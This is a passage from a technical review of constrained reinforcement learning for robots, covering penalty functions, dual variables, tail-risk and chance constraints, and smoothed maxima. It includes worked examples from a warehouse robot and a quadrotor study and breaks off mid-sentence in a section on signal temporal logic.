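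A relaxed barrier avoids the infinite values by switching from the logarithm to another function a distance $\delta$ inside the limit. *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (2015) gives the general definition. The table uses a quadratic with $\delta$ at 5 cm. The slope at the limit is $2/\delta$, so cutting $\delta$ to 1 cm raises it from 4 to 20. According to *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026), a smaller $\delta$ enforces the limit more strictly, but the barrier still amplifies small differences near the boundary.

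The logistic curve never exceeds 1, so one extreme sample cannot dominate a batch. But its slope at contact is only 0.007, so a method that differentiates the cost would barely push a colliding robot away from people.

### Why a smooth penalty leaves some violation

Suppose a robot would like to travel at 2 m/s, loses $(x-2)^2$ for travelling at speed $x$ instead, and has a speed limit of 1 m/s. The right answer is $x=1$. A squared-hinge penalty of weight $\rho$ replaces the limit with

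$$\min_x\;(x-2)^2+\rho\max(0,x-1)^2.$$

Beyond the limit, setting the derivative $2(x-2)+2\rho(x-1)$ to zero gives

$$x=1+\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

A weight of 9 leaves a violation of 0.1 m/s. No finite weight removes it, because at the limit the task term still favours higher speed with a slope of 2, while the penalty's slope is zero. A small enough step over the limit therefore always lowers the total cost, unless the limit doesn't bind and the task term doesn't favour exceeding it.

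A plain hinge of weight $w$ has a slope of $w$ as soon as the robot passes the limit. When $w$ is at least 2, this slope matches or exceeds the pull of the task, and the answer is exactly 1. A dual variable would also settle at 2. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the P3O algorithm, proves the corresponding result for policies: a hinge on the excess over the cost limit gives the same optimal policies as the constraint if its weight is at least the optimal dual variable. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) states that with several constraints, each weight must exceed that constraint's own dual variable.

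The other curves go wrong in different ways on the same problem:

| Penalty | Weight | Resulting speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1.50 |
| Hinge | 2 or more | 1.00 |
| Squared hinge | 9 | 1.10 |
| Squared hinge | 99 | 1.01 |
| Softplus, $0.1\ln(1+e^{(x-1)/0.1})$ | 4 | 1.00 |
| Softplus, same width | 10 | 0.88 |
| Logarithmic barrier, $-\ln(1-x)$ | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Hinge that stops growing at $x=1.2$ | 4 | 2.00 |

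With softplus, the optimum can fall on either side of the limit and matches it at only one weight, while with the barrier it always stops short of the limit. In the last row, the penalty cannot exceed $4\times0.2=0.8$, but obeying the limit raises the task loss by $(1-2)^2=1$, so the best choice is to ignore the limit. A capped penalty needs a cap larger than the most the policy could gain by violating the limit.

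Raising the weight of a squared hinge shrinks the violation but makes the problem harder to optimise. At $\rho=99$ the curvature beyond the limit is 200, against 2 without the penalty, so plain gradient descent needs steps 100 times smaller to remain stable. With a plain hinge, gradient descent can oscillate around the kink at the limit. For a weight of 10 and a step size of 0.01, it moves down by 0.08 m/s when just above the limit and up by 0.02 m/s when just below, and never settles. Exactness also applies only to the optimum, which training may not find, as with the heating policies of Chen and colleagues.

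*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) keeps the hinge but moves its corner. Each update may use only a fixed share of the remaining allowance before the penalty starts. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15 and a share of one half, the next policy can reach a cost of 20 without penalty, and the one after it 22.5. The policy approaches the limit gradually, and the corner ends up at the true limit, so the method avoids the lasting bias of a fixed barrier.

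Noise can also bias the gradient of the squared hinge. The gradient of $\max(0,J_c-d)^2$ is twice the excess times $\nabla J_c$, and training has to estimate both factors. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) warns that multiplying two noisy estimates gives a bias that larger batches do not remove. This is true if the software multiplies the estimates for each episode and then averages the products, but if it averages each factor over the batch before multiplying, the bias shrinks as the batch grows.

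### Tightening the limit or adapting a dual variable

The designer can cancel the leftover violation by starting the squared hinge early, at $1-t$ instead of 1. The solution becomes

$$x=\frac{2+\rho(1-t)}{1+\rho},$$

which equals 1 when $t=1/\rho$. With a weight of 9, starting the penalty at 0.89 m/s gives exactly the intended speed. But the correct $t$ depends on how hard the task pulls. If the robot's preferred speed rises to 3 m/s, the same tightened penalty gives 1.1 m/s and the violation is back.

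A dual variable finds the tightening automatically. In the augmented Lagrangian method, the penalty starts early by $t=\lambda/2\rho$, and after each solution $\lambda$ rises by $2\rho(x-1)$:

| Round | $\lambda$ before | Speed | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1.001 | 1.998 |

The violation falls tenfold each round without any increase in the weight, and if the task changes, $\lambda$ adjusts.

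The dual variable's response to the cost also matters. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$ and limit $d$, the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero when $c<d$ and as large as possible when $c>d$. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that adding $\lambda^2/2\beta$ removes this jump but leaves $\lambda$ at zero until the policy has broken the limit. Then $\lambda=\beta\max(0,c-d)$, and substituting this back into the Lagrangian gives a squared hinge of weight $\beta/2$. This smoothing therefore brings back the leftover violation.

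Their method instead raises $\lambda$ once the average cost plus a second average, weighted towards high-reward episodes, exceeds the limit. If all episodes cost about the same, this happens at half the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, Yu and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions over five runs each:

| When $\lambda$ starts to rise | Updates over the limit | Final cost | Final reward |
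|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost above the limit | 52.9% | 51.4 | 3,227 |
| Weighted cost above half the limit | 24.8% | 25.5 | 3,169 |
| Sum of both averages above the limit | 6.7% | 19.7 | 3,200 |

Acting before the limit was reached reduced reward only slightly here. On a swimming robot, the adaptive version still exceeded the limit at 27.1% of updates, compared with 74.1% for the fixed early start.

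### The price of smoothing in gas storage

Pathwise training needs the simulator's own rules to be smooth as well as the cost. Goloubentsev and Karpichina (2026), in *SNAPO*, measured what this does to a problem with a known good solution. The operator of a gas store decides each day for a year how much gas to inject or withdraw as prices vary. Hard limits apply to the inventory and to the daily flows. SNAPO replaces every maximum in the simulator with

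$$\tfrac12\Big(a+b+\sqrt{(a-b)^2+1/k}\Big),$$

where a larger $k$ gives a sharper corner, and penalises violations with a smoothed squared hinge. It then trains a policy of 822 parameters by differentiating through the whole year. At the default $k=50$, the smoothed version of $\max(0,0)$ is 0.07.

The researchers compared SNAPO with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last day over a grid of inventory levels and keeps the limits hard. Across six price curves without customer demand, SNAPO scored higher on three (by 40%, 9% and 7%) and lower on three (by 10%, 12% and 14%). It tended to score higher when prices were volatile or widely spread, and lower when the problem with hard limits had a sharp, narrow optimum. They report that with random customer demand, SNAPO scored higher on all six curves, by 17% to 174%.

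These wins are hard to interpret. Dynamic programming finds the best policy under hard limits, apart from error caused by its coarse grid, so a 40% win over it suggests that either the grid was poor or the winner faced softer rules. The figures also conflict. In the main results table, dynamic programming with random demand is 5% ahead on the seasonal curve, at 2.47 million against 2.35 million. A later analysis gives its value on the same curve as 2.66 million.

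The distortion was clearest when the dynamic-programming policy was run unchanged in the smoothed simulator and its reported value fell by 62%. The smoothed maximum widens the effective injection and withdrawal limits, which changes the value of each decision, so the simulator scored the policy on a different problem from the one it was optimized for. For the same reason, a warehouse designer cannot meaningfully compare one policy's cost in a smoothed simulator with another's cost under the real limit.

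Goloubentsev and Karpichina then trained at five levels of sharpness. On the seasonal curve, the gap to dynamic programming was 11.4% at $k=10$ and 12.2% at $k=1{,}000$. They conclude that the smoothed and hard problems have different optima. However, the error of the smoothed maximum falls tenfold over that range, so the gap should have shrunk if smoothing caused it. A more likely cause is that gradient training stops at a local optimum, or that the fixed-weight squared penalty remains a soft constraint at any $k$.

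Smoothing also had a clear benefit. SNAPO trained in 47 seconds. Untuned PPO and soft actor-critic took 206 and about 14,000 seconds, respectively, and reached values of only 1.41 and 1.07 million.

The method failed on the standard task of swinging a hanging pendulum upright with a motor. The usual cost contains the squared angle from upright, which has a kink where the angle wraps round. The smooth replacement, $1-\cos\theta$, has a slope of zero when the pendulum hangs straight down, which is where the policy needs to start moving. Training produced a policy that did almost nothing. Before using a smooth cost, a designer should check its slope in the states that an untrained policy visits most.

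### Units and constraints of different sizes

The constant $k$ has implicit units. With $k=50$, a smoothed hinge equals 7 cm at the limit if the robot's clearance is in metres, but 0.7 mm if it is in centimetres. Dual updates are even more sensitive to the choice of units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the cost by 100, so with the same step size, each update changes $\lambda$ by 100 times as much. Since $\lambda$ then multiplies a cost 100 times as large, the correction is 10,000 times as strong.

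With several constraints, the one in the largest units dominates the total, as *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) notes in a study of spacecraft. In the warehouse, 50 N of excess force would swamp a 0.1 m shortfall in clearance. There are three common remedies:

- Divide each quantity by its limit, so that 1 always means "at the limit". This fails when the limit is zero, as with a ban on contact. A tolerance based on harm, such as the force that causes pain, works better there.
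- Keep each step's cost between 0 and 1 and scale the cost limit to match. *LOCU* (2026) multiplies a target rate per step by $1/(1-\gamma)$. A target of 1% with $\gamma=0.99$ gives a limit of 1.
- Divide each violation by the largest one seen recently in training. This needs no prior knowledge, but the scale moves. Early on, when the worst violation is 50 cm, a 5 cm violation scores 0.1. Once the worst is 5 cm, the same violation scores 1.

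### Constraints as terminations

The best-known use of the moving scale is a method for legged robots from Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*. A violation gives the policy a chance of losing all its future reward. If $c_i^+$ is the violation of constraint $i$ and $c_i^{\max}$ a running average of the largest violation in each batch, the probability of termination is

$$\delta=\max_i\;p_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Big).$$

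The simulation continues, and the software only multiplies the current and later rewards by $1-\delta$, which takes a few extra lines of code in PPO. Hard constraints, such as keeping the knees off the ground, have $p_i=1$. For soft constraints, $p_i$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the policy can explore first.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a soft clearance limit with $p=0.25$, the recent worst violation is 20 cm, and the robot is 5 cm too close. Then $\delta=0.0625$. If its expected future reward is 80 units, that step removes 5 of them, and ten such steps in a row remove 48% of its future reward. The designer has no penalty weight to tune against the reward, because the penalty is a share of the reward. But less future reward remains as the delivery nears its end, so a violation just before the destination is barely penalized.

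Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. In simulation on flat ground, their method earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the motor torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their own version of P3O earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Two variants that cut off all reward after any violation earned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates something. With their method, the real robot got over stairs, a slope and a platform in 79% of 160 attempts, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

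The moving scale is sensitive to outliers. If a simulator glitch makes the worst violation 5 m, a 5 cm violation scores only 0.01. *SoloParkour* (2024) takes the square root of each violation before scaling it, which raises that score to 0.1. The square root has infinite slope at zero, which is a problem for methods that differentiate the cost but not for PPO.

### Later versions and their limits

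*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) starts the penalty before the limit. The new method divides each quantity by its limit. Between 70% and 100% of the limit, the termination probability follows $1-(1-u)^\kappa$, where $u$ rises from 0 to 1 over that range. Beyond the limit, the method uses a violation term like the original's. With $\kappa=2$, a simulated humanoid's arms moved too abruptly in 0.12% of time steps, compared with 1.43% with the original method.

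Most of that improvement probably comes from setting separate limits for the arms and legs. The original method had to use the loose leg limits for the whole body, while the new one had tighter limits for the arms. The average rate of change of the arm commands was 1.63 with the original method, 0.83 with separate limits alone and 0.65 with the early penalty added.

The curve is also steepest where it starts and flat at the limit, the reverse of a logarithmic barrier. With $\kappa=6$, a joint at 85% of its limit incurs 98% of the maximum penalty short of a violation, so the effective limit is closer to 70%. Violations became rarer at that setting, but the error in following speed commands rose from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s. Starting the curve at 50% of the limit made training collapse, and arm acceleration exceeded its limit in 3.5% of steps.

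A policy trained with a capped penalty may still violate a limit that conflicts with its task. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged lunar robot with an arm to reach targets up to 2.5 m away in 10 seconds, with a soft speed limit of 0.25 m/s. It never broke a hard constraint in 5,000 test episodes, but it exceeded the speed limit 11.6% of the time. The farthest targets required the full 0.25 m/s throughout, and because the probability of termination was capped at 25% per step, speeding sometimes increased the expected reward. Other soft limits did not conflict with the task in this way. Knee torque was too high 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a policy trained without soft constraints.

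Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found a flaw in combining terminations with negative rewards. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 1.4 for energy use, a total of −0.4. A violation with $\delta=0.25$ multiplies this total by $1-\delta$, giving −0.3, so breaking the limit improves the score. They therefore replaced each penalty $\psi$ with a positive reward, $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, which can only shrink when $\delta$ rises. The algebra is convincing, but their experiments varied the constraints, not the form of the reward. The humanoid study, by contrast, kept several negative reward terms.

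An exponential reward also has flat regions. With a width of 1 m, it barely changes between an error of 10 cm (0.90) and one of 2 cm (0.98), and with a width of 2 cm it is practically zero at the start of an episode. The lunar robot's reward therefore narrows in steps as the error falls. A designer who copies this should check the switching points, because narrowing from 20 cm to 5 cm at an error of 10 cm, for example, would cut the reward from 0.61 to 0.14 just as the arm got closer.

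Termination also limits the chance of losing future reward, rather than the expected total cost. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) study a version in which the chance of keeping future reward is $e^{-\lambda c}$ at each step. They prove that this chance can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without limit. With $\lambda=1$, a policy with a total violation of 0.01 in every episode keeps its reward with probability 0.99. So does a policy with no violation in 99 of 100 episodes and a total of 1,000 in the other, although its average cost is 1,000 times higher. The method worked well on a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, where the violations were signs of a deteriorating gait. For a warehouse robot, this saturating curve would give a rare severe accident the same weight as many small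 violations, so the designer needs a hard constraint or a separate limit for contact.

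## Combining many time steps and rules into one constraint

A cost function gives one number per time step, but updating the dual variable requires a single number to compare with the cost limit. A delivery by the warehouse robot has 1,000 steps, so the designer has to combine costs twice, first over the steps of one delivery and then over many deliveries. The usual benchmarks add up the costs in each episode and average the totals over episodes. Combining the costs in other ways makes the same limit mean something very different.

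### Four deliveries

The straight-line cost from earlier is 0 at a clearance of 1 m or more, 1 at 0.5 m and 2 at contact. A cost above 1 is a violation.

| Delivery | What happens | Total | Average per step | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody comes within a metre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 steps at 75 cm | 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 steps at 40 cm | 12 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| D | 5 steps of contact | 10 | 0.01 | 2 |

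B has the highest total of the deliveries, although it contains no violation, and the collision has a lower total than both other encounters. The average per step gives the same order here, and a robot could also lower it by taking a longer route. The maximum ranks the deliveries by how close the robot came, but ignores duration. Half a second of contact and a minute of contact both score 2, so a designer who worries that the robot could pin someone against a shelf also needs a limit on duration.

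Now suppose a policy makes ten deliveries: six like A, two like B, one like C and one like D.

| Aggregate | Value | What a limit on it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 12.2 | Long-run exposure; good deliveries offset bad ones |
| Average maximum | 0.42 | The closest approach in an average delivery |
| Share of deliveries with a violation | 20% | How often violations happen, but not how severe they are |
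| Average of the worst 10% of totals | 50 | Exposure in the worst deliveries |
| Average of the worst 10% of maxima | 2 | Severity in the worst deliveries |
| Largest cost in any delivery | 2 | The single worst moment |

A limit of 1 on the average maximum would accept this policy, even though one delivery in five contains a violation. The delivery with the highest total is harmless, so averaging only the worst deliveries does not fix a poor choice of aggregate within each delivery.

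### The worst episodes

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst cases. If $q(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed, the CVaR of the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}q(u)\,du.$$

With 100 test episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR is the average of the ten highest costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, below the usual benchmark limit of 25, but the CVaR is 100.

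The *value at risk* is the cost at the edge of the worst group. Limiting it limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, train policies under this kind of limit, and note that people in finance often prefer CVaR as a conservative bound on the value at risk. The bound holds because the average of the worst 10% is at least as large as the smallest cost among them, so a CVaR of 25 means that at most 10% of episodes have a cost above 25. However, limiting the share of episodes above 25 does not limit the CVaR. If 10% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the share above 25 is still 10%, but the CVaR is 1,000.

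Cantelli's inequality bounds the same probability using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost:

$$P(C\ge d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

In the example above, $\sigma$ is 30, so the bound for $d=25$ is $900/(900+225)=80\%$, while the true figure is 10%. A limit based on this inequality is safe but can be far stricter than the designer intended. Tangri and Calliess found that their method maintained safety more reliably than the alternatives they tested on three benchmark tasks.

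Tetteh and Fleming measured the CVaR of policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. The worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average cost, so the usual report of average cost would have shown a problem. The exception was CPO on one task, where the average cost was 19 and the CVaR was 139.

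Stricter constraints did not solve the problem on that task. Tetteh and Fleming tried 16 settings of methods that included constraints on the CVaR itself. None brought the CVaR below about 130, and reward collapsed as the constraints tightened. Simulated running tasks with a speed limit were easier. A method that penalises the predicted CVaR of each action met the tail limit in every training run on three of four tasks. A version that penalised only the average also met the limit on the two tasks where they tested it.

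Their explanation is that a policy can control its worst episodes only if it can often be safe and successful in the same episode. On one running task, every test episode stayed within the limit and reward was high. On a button-pressing task, at most 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward. The explanation is plausible, but all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so other differences between the two kinds of task could be responsible. For the warehouse, the explanation suggests checking whether a crowded floor allows any deliveries that are both quick and safe before concluding that the aggregate is the problem.

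Ending an episode at a collision can distort any total cost summed over time steps. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the cost starts at a danger distance, and the episode ends at a smaller collision distance. A robot that crashes early therefore stops accumulating cost, so the cost assigned to the collision must be at least as large as the cost of the steps it cuts off.

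### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an event, such as at least one violation during a delivery. It is easy to explain to a safety officer, but Mestres and colleagues found that its sparse signal tended to stall training. Limiting the expected number of violating steps provides a denser training signal. By the union bound, it also limits the probability of any violation, though often more strictly than necessary.

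Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise based on overlapping windows of $N+1$ steps. An episode of $n$ steps has $n-N$ windows, and they require

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of entirely safe windows}]\ge n-N-\delta,$$

which allows an average of at most $\delta$ unsafe windows. With $N=0$, each window is one step, so this limits the number of violating steps. With $N=n-1$, there is only one window, so it limits the probability of any violation. At every window length, that probability is at most $\delta$.

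Intermediate windows can be stricter than both extremes. One bad step in the middle of a delivery falls in one window of one step, ten windows of ten steps and one window of 1,000 steps. With $\delta=1\%$, ten-step windows allow such a violation in only one delivery in 1,000, while the extremes allow it in one in 100. Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids this problem because it uses the windows only to reward safe behaviour and adjusts the dual variable according to whether whole episodes were safe. They report a better balance of reward and safety than either extreme on simulated driving and rolling tasks.

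*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also tests a trained policy on fresh trajectories and accepts it only if the upper confidence bound on its violation probability is within the limit. Otherwise, the result is "unresolved". The earlier test, with no violations in 300 deliveries, meets this standard for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. A test that allows one violation needs 473 deliveries, and the designer must choose between the two tests before starting.

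### Limits on the peak

A designer who cares most about severity can constrain the maximum cost of an episode. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it with a recursion similar to the one for reachability. For episodes of fixed length, it is

$$Q(s,a)=\max\{c(s),\;\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V$ averages $Q$ over the policy's actions. The average inside the maximum can hide rare accidents. If the present cost is 0 and the next step has a 10% chance of contact, with cost 2, the value is only 0.2. A limit of 1 accepts this even though one delivery in ten ends in a collision.

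A dual variable may also fail to find the best policy under such a limit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove this with an example that has two actions. "Stop" earns 4, costs nothing and ends the episode. "Continue" earns 8, costs 0.5 and leads to the same choice again, with later rewards discounted by 0.9 per step. A policy that stops with probability $p$ at each step has an average peak cost of $(1-p)/2$, so a limit of 0.4 requires $p\ge0.2$. The best permitted return is

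$$\frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p}=25.7\quad\text{at } p=0.2.$$

But for any $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is highest at one of the extremes. It is $80-0.1\lambda$ for the policy that never stops and $4+0.4\lambda$ for the policy that stops at once. Both equal 64.8 at $\lambda=152$. The published proof has a sign error in $\lambda$, but the gap between 64.8 and 25.7 is real. Training can therefore swing between a policy that breaks the limit and one that earns almost nothing. With an ordinary total cost, the intermediate policies would tie with the extremes at the right $\lambda$.

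The example also shows that a limit on the average peak can allow most episodes to exceed that limit. At $p=0.2$, the robot continues at least once in 80% of episodes, so its peak cost in those episodes is 0.5, even though the limit is 0.4. If the cost must never exceed 0.4, the only acceptable policy is to stop immediately.

Their alternative drops the dual variable and minimises the larger of two numbers: the task loss divided by a constant $\beta$, and the amount by which the peak exceeds its limit. Training therefore reduces the peak while it is too high and otherwise improves task performance. If the task loss per step is between 0 and 1, the violation at the optimum is at most $1/(\beta(1-\gamma))$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=1{,}000$, this bound is 0.1.

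They tested this by balancing a pole on a simulated cart while gravity varied at random. A policy trained with varying gravity had a peak cost of zero when gravity varied more widely than in training, while a policy trained with a dual variable exceeded the limit. But the second policy was trained with fixed gravity and a constraint on total cost, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the duality gap.

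### Smooth maxima

The gradient of a maximum depends only on the worst step, and it jumps when a different step becomes the worst. Pathwise training therefore usually replaces the maximum with a smooth function. For $m$ costs and a sharpness $\kappa$, the two common choices are *log-sum-exp* (LSE) and *log-mean-exp* (LME):

$$\mathrm{LSE}=\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\kappa c_i},\qquad \mathrm{LME}=\frac1\kappa\ln\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\kappa c_i}\Big).$$

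Let $M$ be the largest cost. The sum of exponentials is at least $e^{\kappa M}$, its largest term, and at most $m\,e^{\kappa M}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\kappa$ gives

$$M\le\mathrm{LSE}\le M+\frac{\ln m}{\kappa},\qquad M-\frac{\ln m}{\kappa}\le\mathrm{LME}\le M.$$

For 300 steps and $\kappa=20$, the largest error is $5.70/20=0.285$.

LSE overstates the maximum most when all the costs are equal, and LME understates it most when there is one isolated peak. If one of 300 steps has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, LSE is 1.00 and LME is 0.715. With ten such steps, they are 1.115 and 0.830. A limit $d$ on LME therefore guarantees only that the maximum is below $d+\ln m/\kappa$, so a designer who needs a firm limit should first subtract $\ln m/\kappa$ from $d$. An advantage of LME is that its value does not change if an episode gets longer while the proportion of steps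 at each cost stays the same.

LSE and LME differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient. The weight on step $i$ is $e^{\kappa c_i}/\sum_j e^{\kappa c_j}$. With $\kappa=20$, one step at a cost of 0.6 among 299 steps at 0.3 receives 57% of the weight. Among 2,999 such steps, it receives 12%. The same dangerous step can therefore receive a weaker correction in a longer episode.

### The quadrotor study

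*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, published in October 2026, combines LME with a bounded cost. The drone has to fly to a target among vertical cylinders. With $s$ as the clearance to the nearest cylinder, the cost at each step is

$$c(s)=\big[1+(c_{\max}-1)\tanh(K\,S(-s))\big]\,e^{-\beta S(s)},$$

where $S(x)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$. The researchers set $c_{\max}=2$, $K=1$ and $\beta=4$. Outside an obstacle, the cost is roughly $e^{-4s}$, which is 0.02 at 1 m and 0.37 at 25 cm. At the surface it is about 0.97, and inside the obstacle it rises more and more slowly towards 2. The cost limit of 0.35 corresponds to a clearance of 26 cm.

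The software applies LME twice, first over the 300 steps of a flight with $\kappa=20$ and then over 256 simultaneous flights with $\kappa=5$. The error from the second LME can reach $\ln 256/5=1.11$. A flight straight through the centre of a cylinder has an LME of about 1.4. If the other 255 flights stay well clear, at about 0.02 each, the combined cost is 0.34 and the batch still meets the limit. The constraint therefore gives bad flights more weight without limiting the worst one.

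#### Why the dual variable settles

With the bounded cost, the dual variable settled at 2.29. When the researchers replaced it with an unbounded cost from an earlier method, with its limit set to match the same clearance, the dual variable kept increasing.

The difference comes from how much each cost can raise or lower $\lambda$. The unbounded cost grows in proportion to penetration depth but is almost zero at a safe clearance, so a violation can raise $\lambda$ a lot, while a safe batch hardly lowers it. The bounded cost has a maximum of 2 and a constraint limit of 0.35. With the study's step size of 0.05, an update can therefore raise $\lambda$ by at most 0.0825 and lower it by at most 0.0175. These amounts are unequal, but close enough for $\lambda$ to recover. The study gives no collision rate for the policy trained with the unbounded cost, so this test supports the claim about stable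 training but not a claim about safer flight.

#### Results in simulation

The main test had 10,240 scenarios, with 160 obstructed routes in each of 64 obstacle layouts. Each flight lasted 600 steps. In the table, "clearance" is the fifth percentile of the closest approach.

| Training | Reached the goal | Collisions | Clearance | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 0.44% | 0.018 m | 1.17 |
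| Earlier method, fixed collision penalty | 100% | 0% | 0.665 m | 1.70 |
| PPO with that penalty | 90.5% | 0.18% | 0.504 m | 3.48 |
| New cost, $\lambda$ fixed at 4 | 100% | 99.23% | −0.662 m | 0.34 |
| New cost, $\lambda$ fixed at 16 | 67.9% | 8.66% | −0.044 m | 6.76 |
| New cost, $\lambda$ fixed at 32 | 19.4% | 0.29% | 0.081 m | 12.05 |
| Limit of 5 on total cost | 10.3% | 4.12% | 0.042 m | 6.40 |
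| Limit of 40 on total cost | 97.7% | 92.75% | −0.664 m | 0.52 |

The earlier method with a fixed penalty was clearly the safest. The new policy had a 31% lower task cost, which covers speed and smoothness, but it flew much closer to obstacles. The study measures collisions and clearance from the drone's centre of mass. In one of every 20 flights, the centre came within 1.8 cm of a cylinder or entered it, and any normal-sized drone would have hit it. A designer would have to enlarge the obstacles by at least the drone's radius.

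The new policy also exceeded its training limit in the test, with an average LME per flight of 0.571 against a limit of 0.35. These values correspond to clearances of 14 cm and 26 cm. This may be partly because an obstacle blocked every test route. The study's convergence theorem does not rule out this result, because it guarantees only that training will keep returning to policies near the limit, under assumptions that include shrinking step sizes.

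The comparison with fixed $\lambda$ is hard to interpret. The adaptive method ended with $\lambda$ at 2.29 and few collisions, while keeping $\lambda=4$ throughout training led to collisions in almost every flight. A larger fixed weight should not make a policy less safe. The adaptive run started at $\lambda=8$, so it probably learned to fly around obstacles early and kept doing so as $\lambda$ fell. A run with $\lambda$ fixed at 8 would have helped test this explanation, but the study reports only 4, 16 and 32.

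A second test had eight cylinders instead of four, as little as half a metre apart. The new policy reached the goal in 99.0% of 2,112 scenarios, and the fixed-penalty policy in 58.3%. This is the best evidence for the new method. However, the fixed-penalty policy usually kept well over half a metre away from obstacles, and any path through a half-metre gap comes within 25 cm of a cylinder. A lower penalty weight might have allowed it through. Reaching the goal does not mean a flight was safe. In the worst 5% of flights, the new policy went at least 19 cm into an obstacle, and the fixed-penalty policy at least 38 cm.

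The researchers also checked how well each aggregate separates colliding flights from safe ones. The AUC was 0.998 for LME, 0.697 for the sum and 1.000 for the exact maximum. The maximum has to score 1.000 because a collision is defined as a clearance below zero, and the cost always rises as clearance falls. The test therefore shows that LME, unlike the sum, is a close substitute for the maximum, but it doesn't show whether clearance is the right quantity to limit.

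#### Hardware flights

The policy transferred without retraining to a more detailed simulator and a real drone. In 100 simulated flights, the deepest incursion into an obstacle averaged 1.9 cm, and the worst was 9.7 cm. The researchers repeated 10 of those flights on the real drone and recorded no incursions. On a 12-leg circuit around four cylinders, the drone reached every goal but went 8 cm into an obstacle on one leg. The policy was avoiding virtual cylinders, with physical objects as stand-ins, so an incursion did not necessarily mean a crash.

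A motion-capture system helped measure the drone's position, and the software had the position of every obstacle. These flights are therefore good evidence that the policy can cope with real flight dynamics, but not that it can cope with poor measurements. A warehouse robot that has to find people with its own scanner has a harder task.

### Turning a written rule into a score

A maximum can express "never come closer than half a metre", but many safety rules also depend on order or timing, such as "slow down within one second of a person entering the zone". *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for such rules. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) gives the example of reaching a goal within five seconds while staying in a safe region.

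Let "near" mean that a person is within 2 m and "slow" mean a speed of at most 0.5 m/s. For a delivery of length $H$, the slowing rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,H]}\big(\text{near}\Rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}\,\text{slow}\big).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in the interval". Writing the formula reveals that the sentence does not say how long the robot must stay slow. The formula lets the robot speed up again beside the person, as long as it slows down once in every second. If the robot must stay slow for two seconds, the designer should replace "slow" with $\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}\,\text{slow}$.

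STL also gives each trajectory a *robustness score*, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. Each condition first becomes a signed margin. The rest follows from a few substitutions:

| Part of the rule | Score |
|---|---|
| not A | $-A$ |
| A and B | $\min(A,B)$ |
| A or B | $\max(A,B)$ |
| if A then B | $\max(-A,B)$ |
| always A | Minimum of A over the interval |
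| at some time A | Maximum of A over the interval |

Let $d_t$ be the distance to the nearest person and $v_t$ the robot's speed. Dividing each margin by its threshold makes metres and metres per second comparable. The score is then

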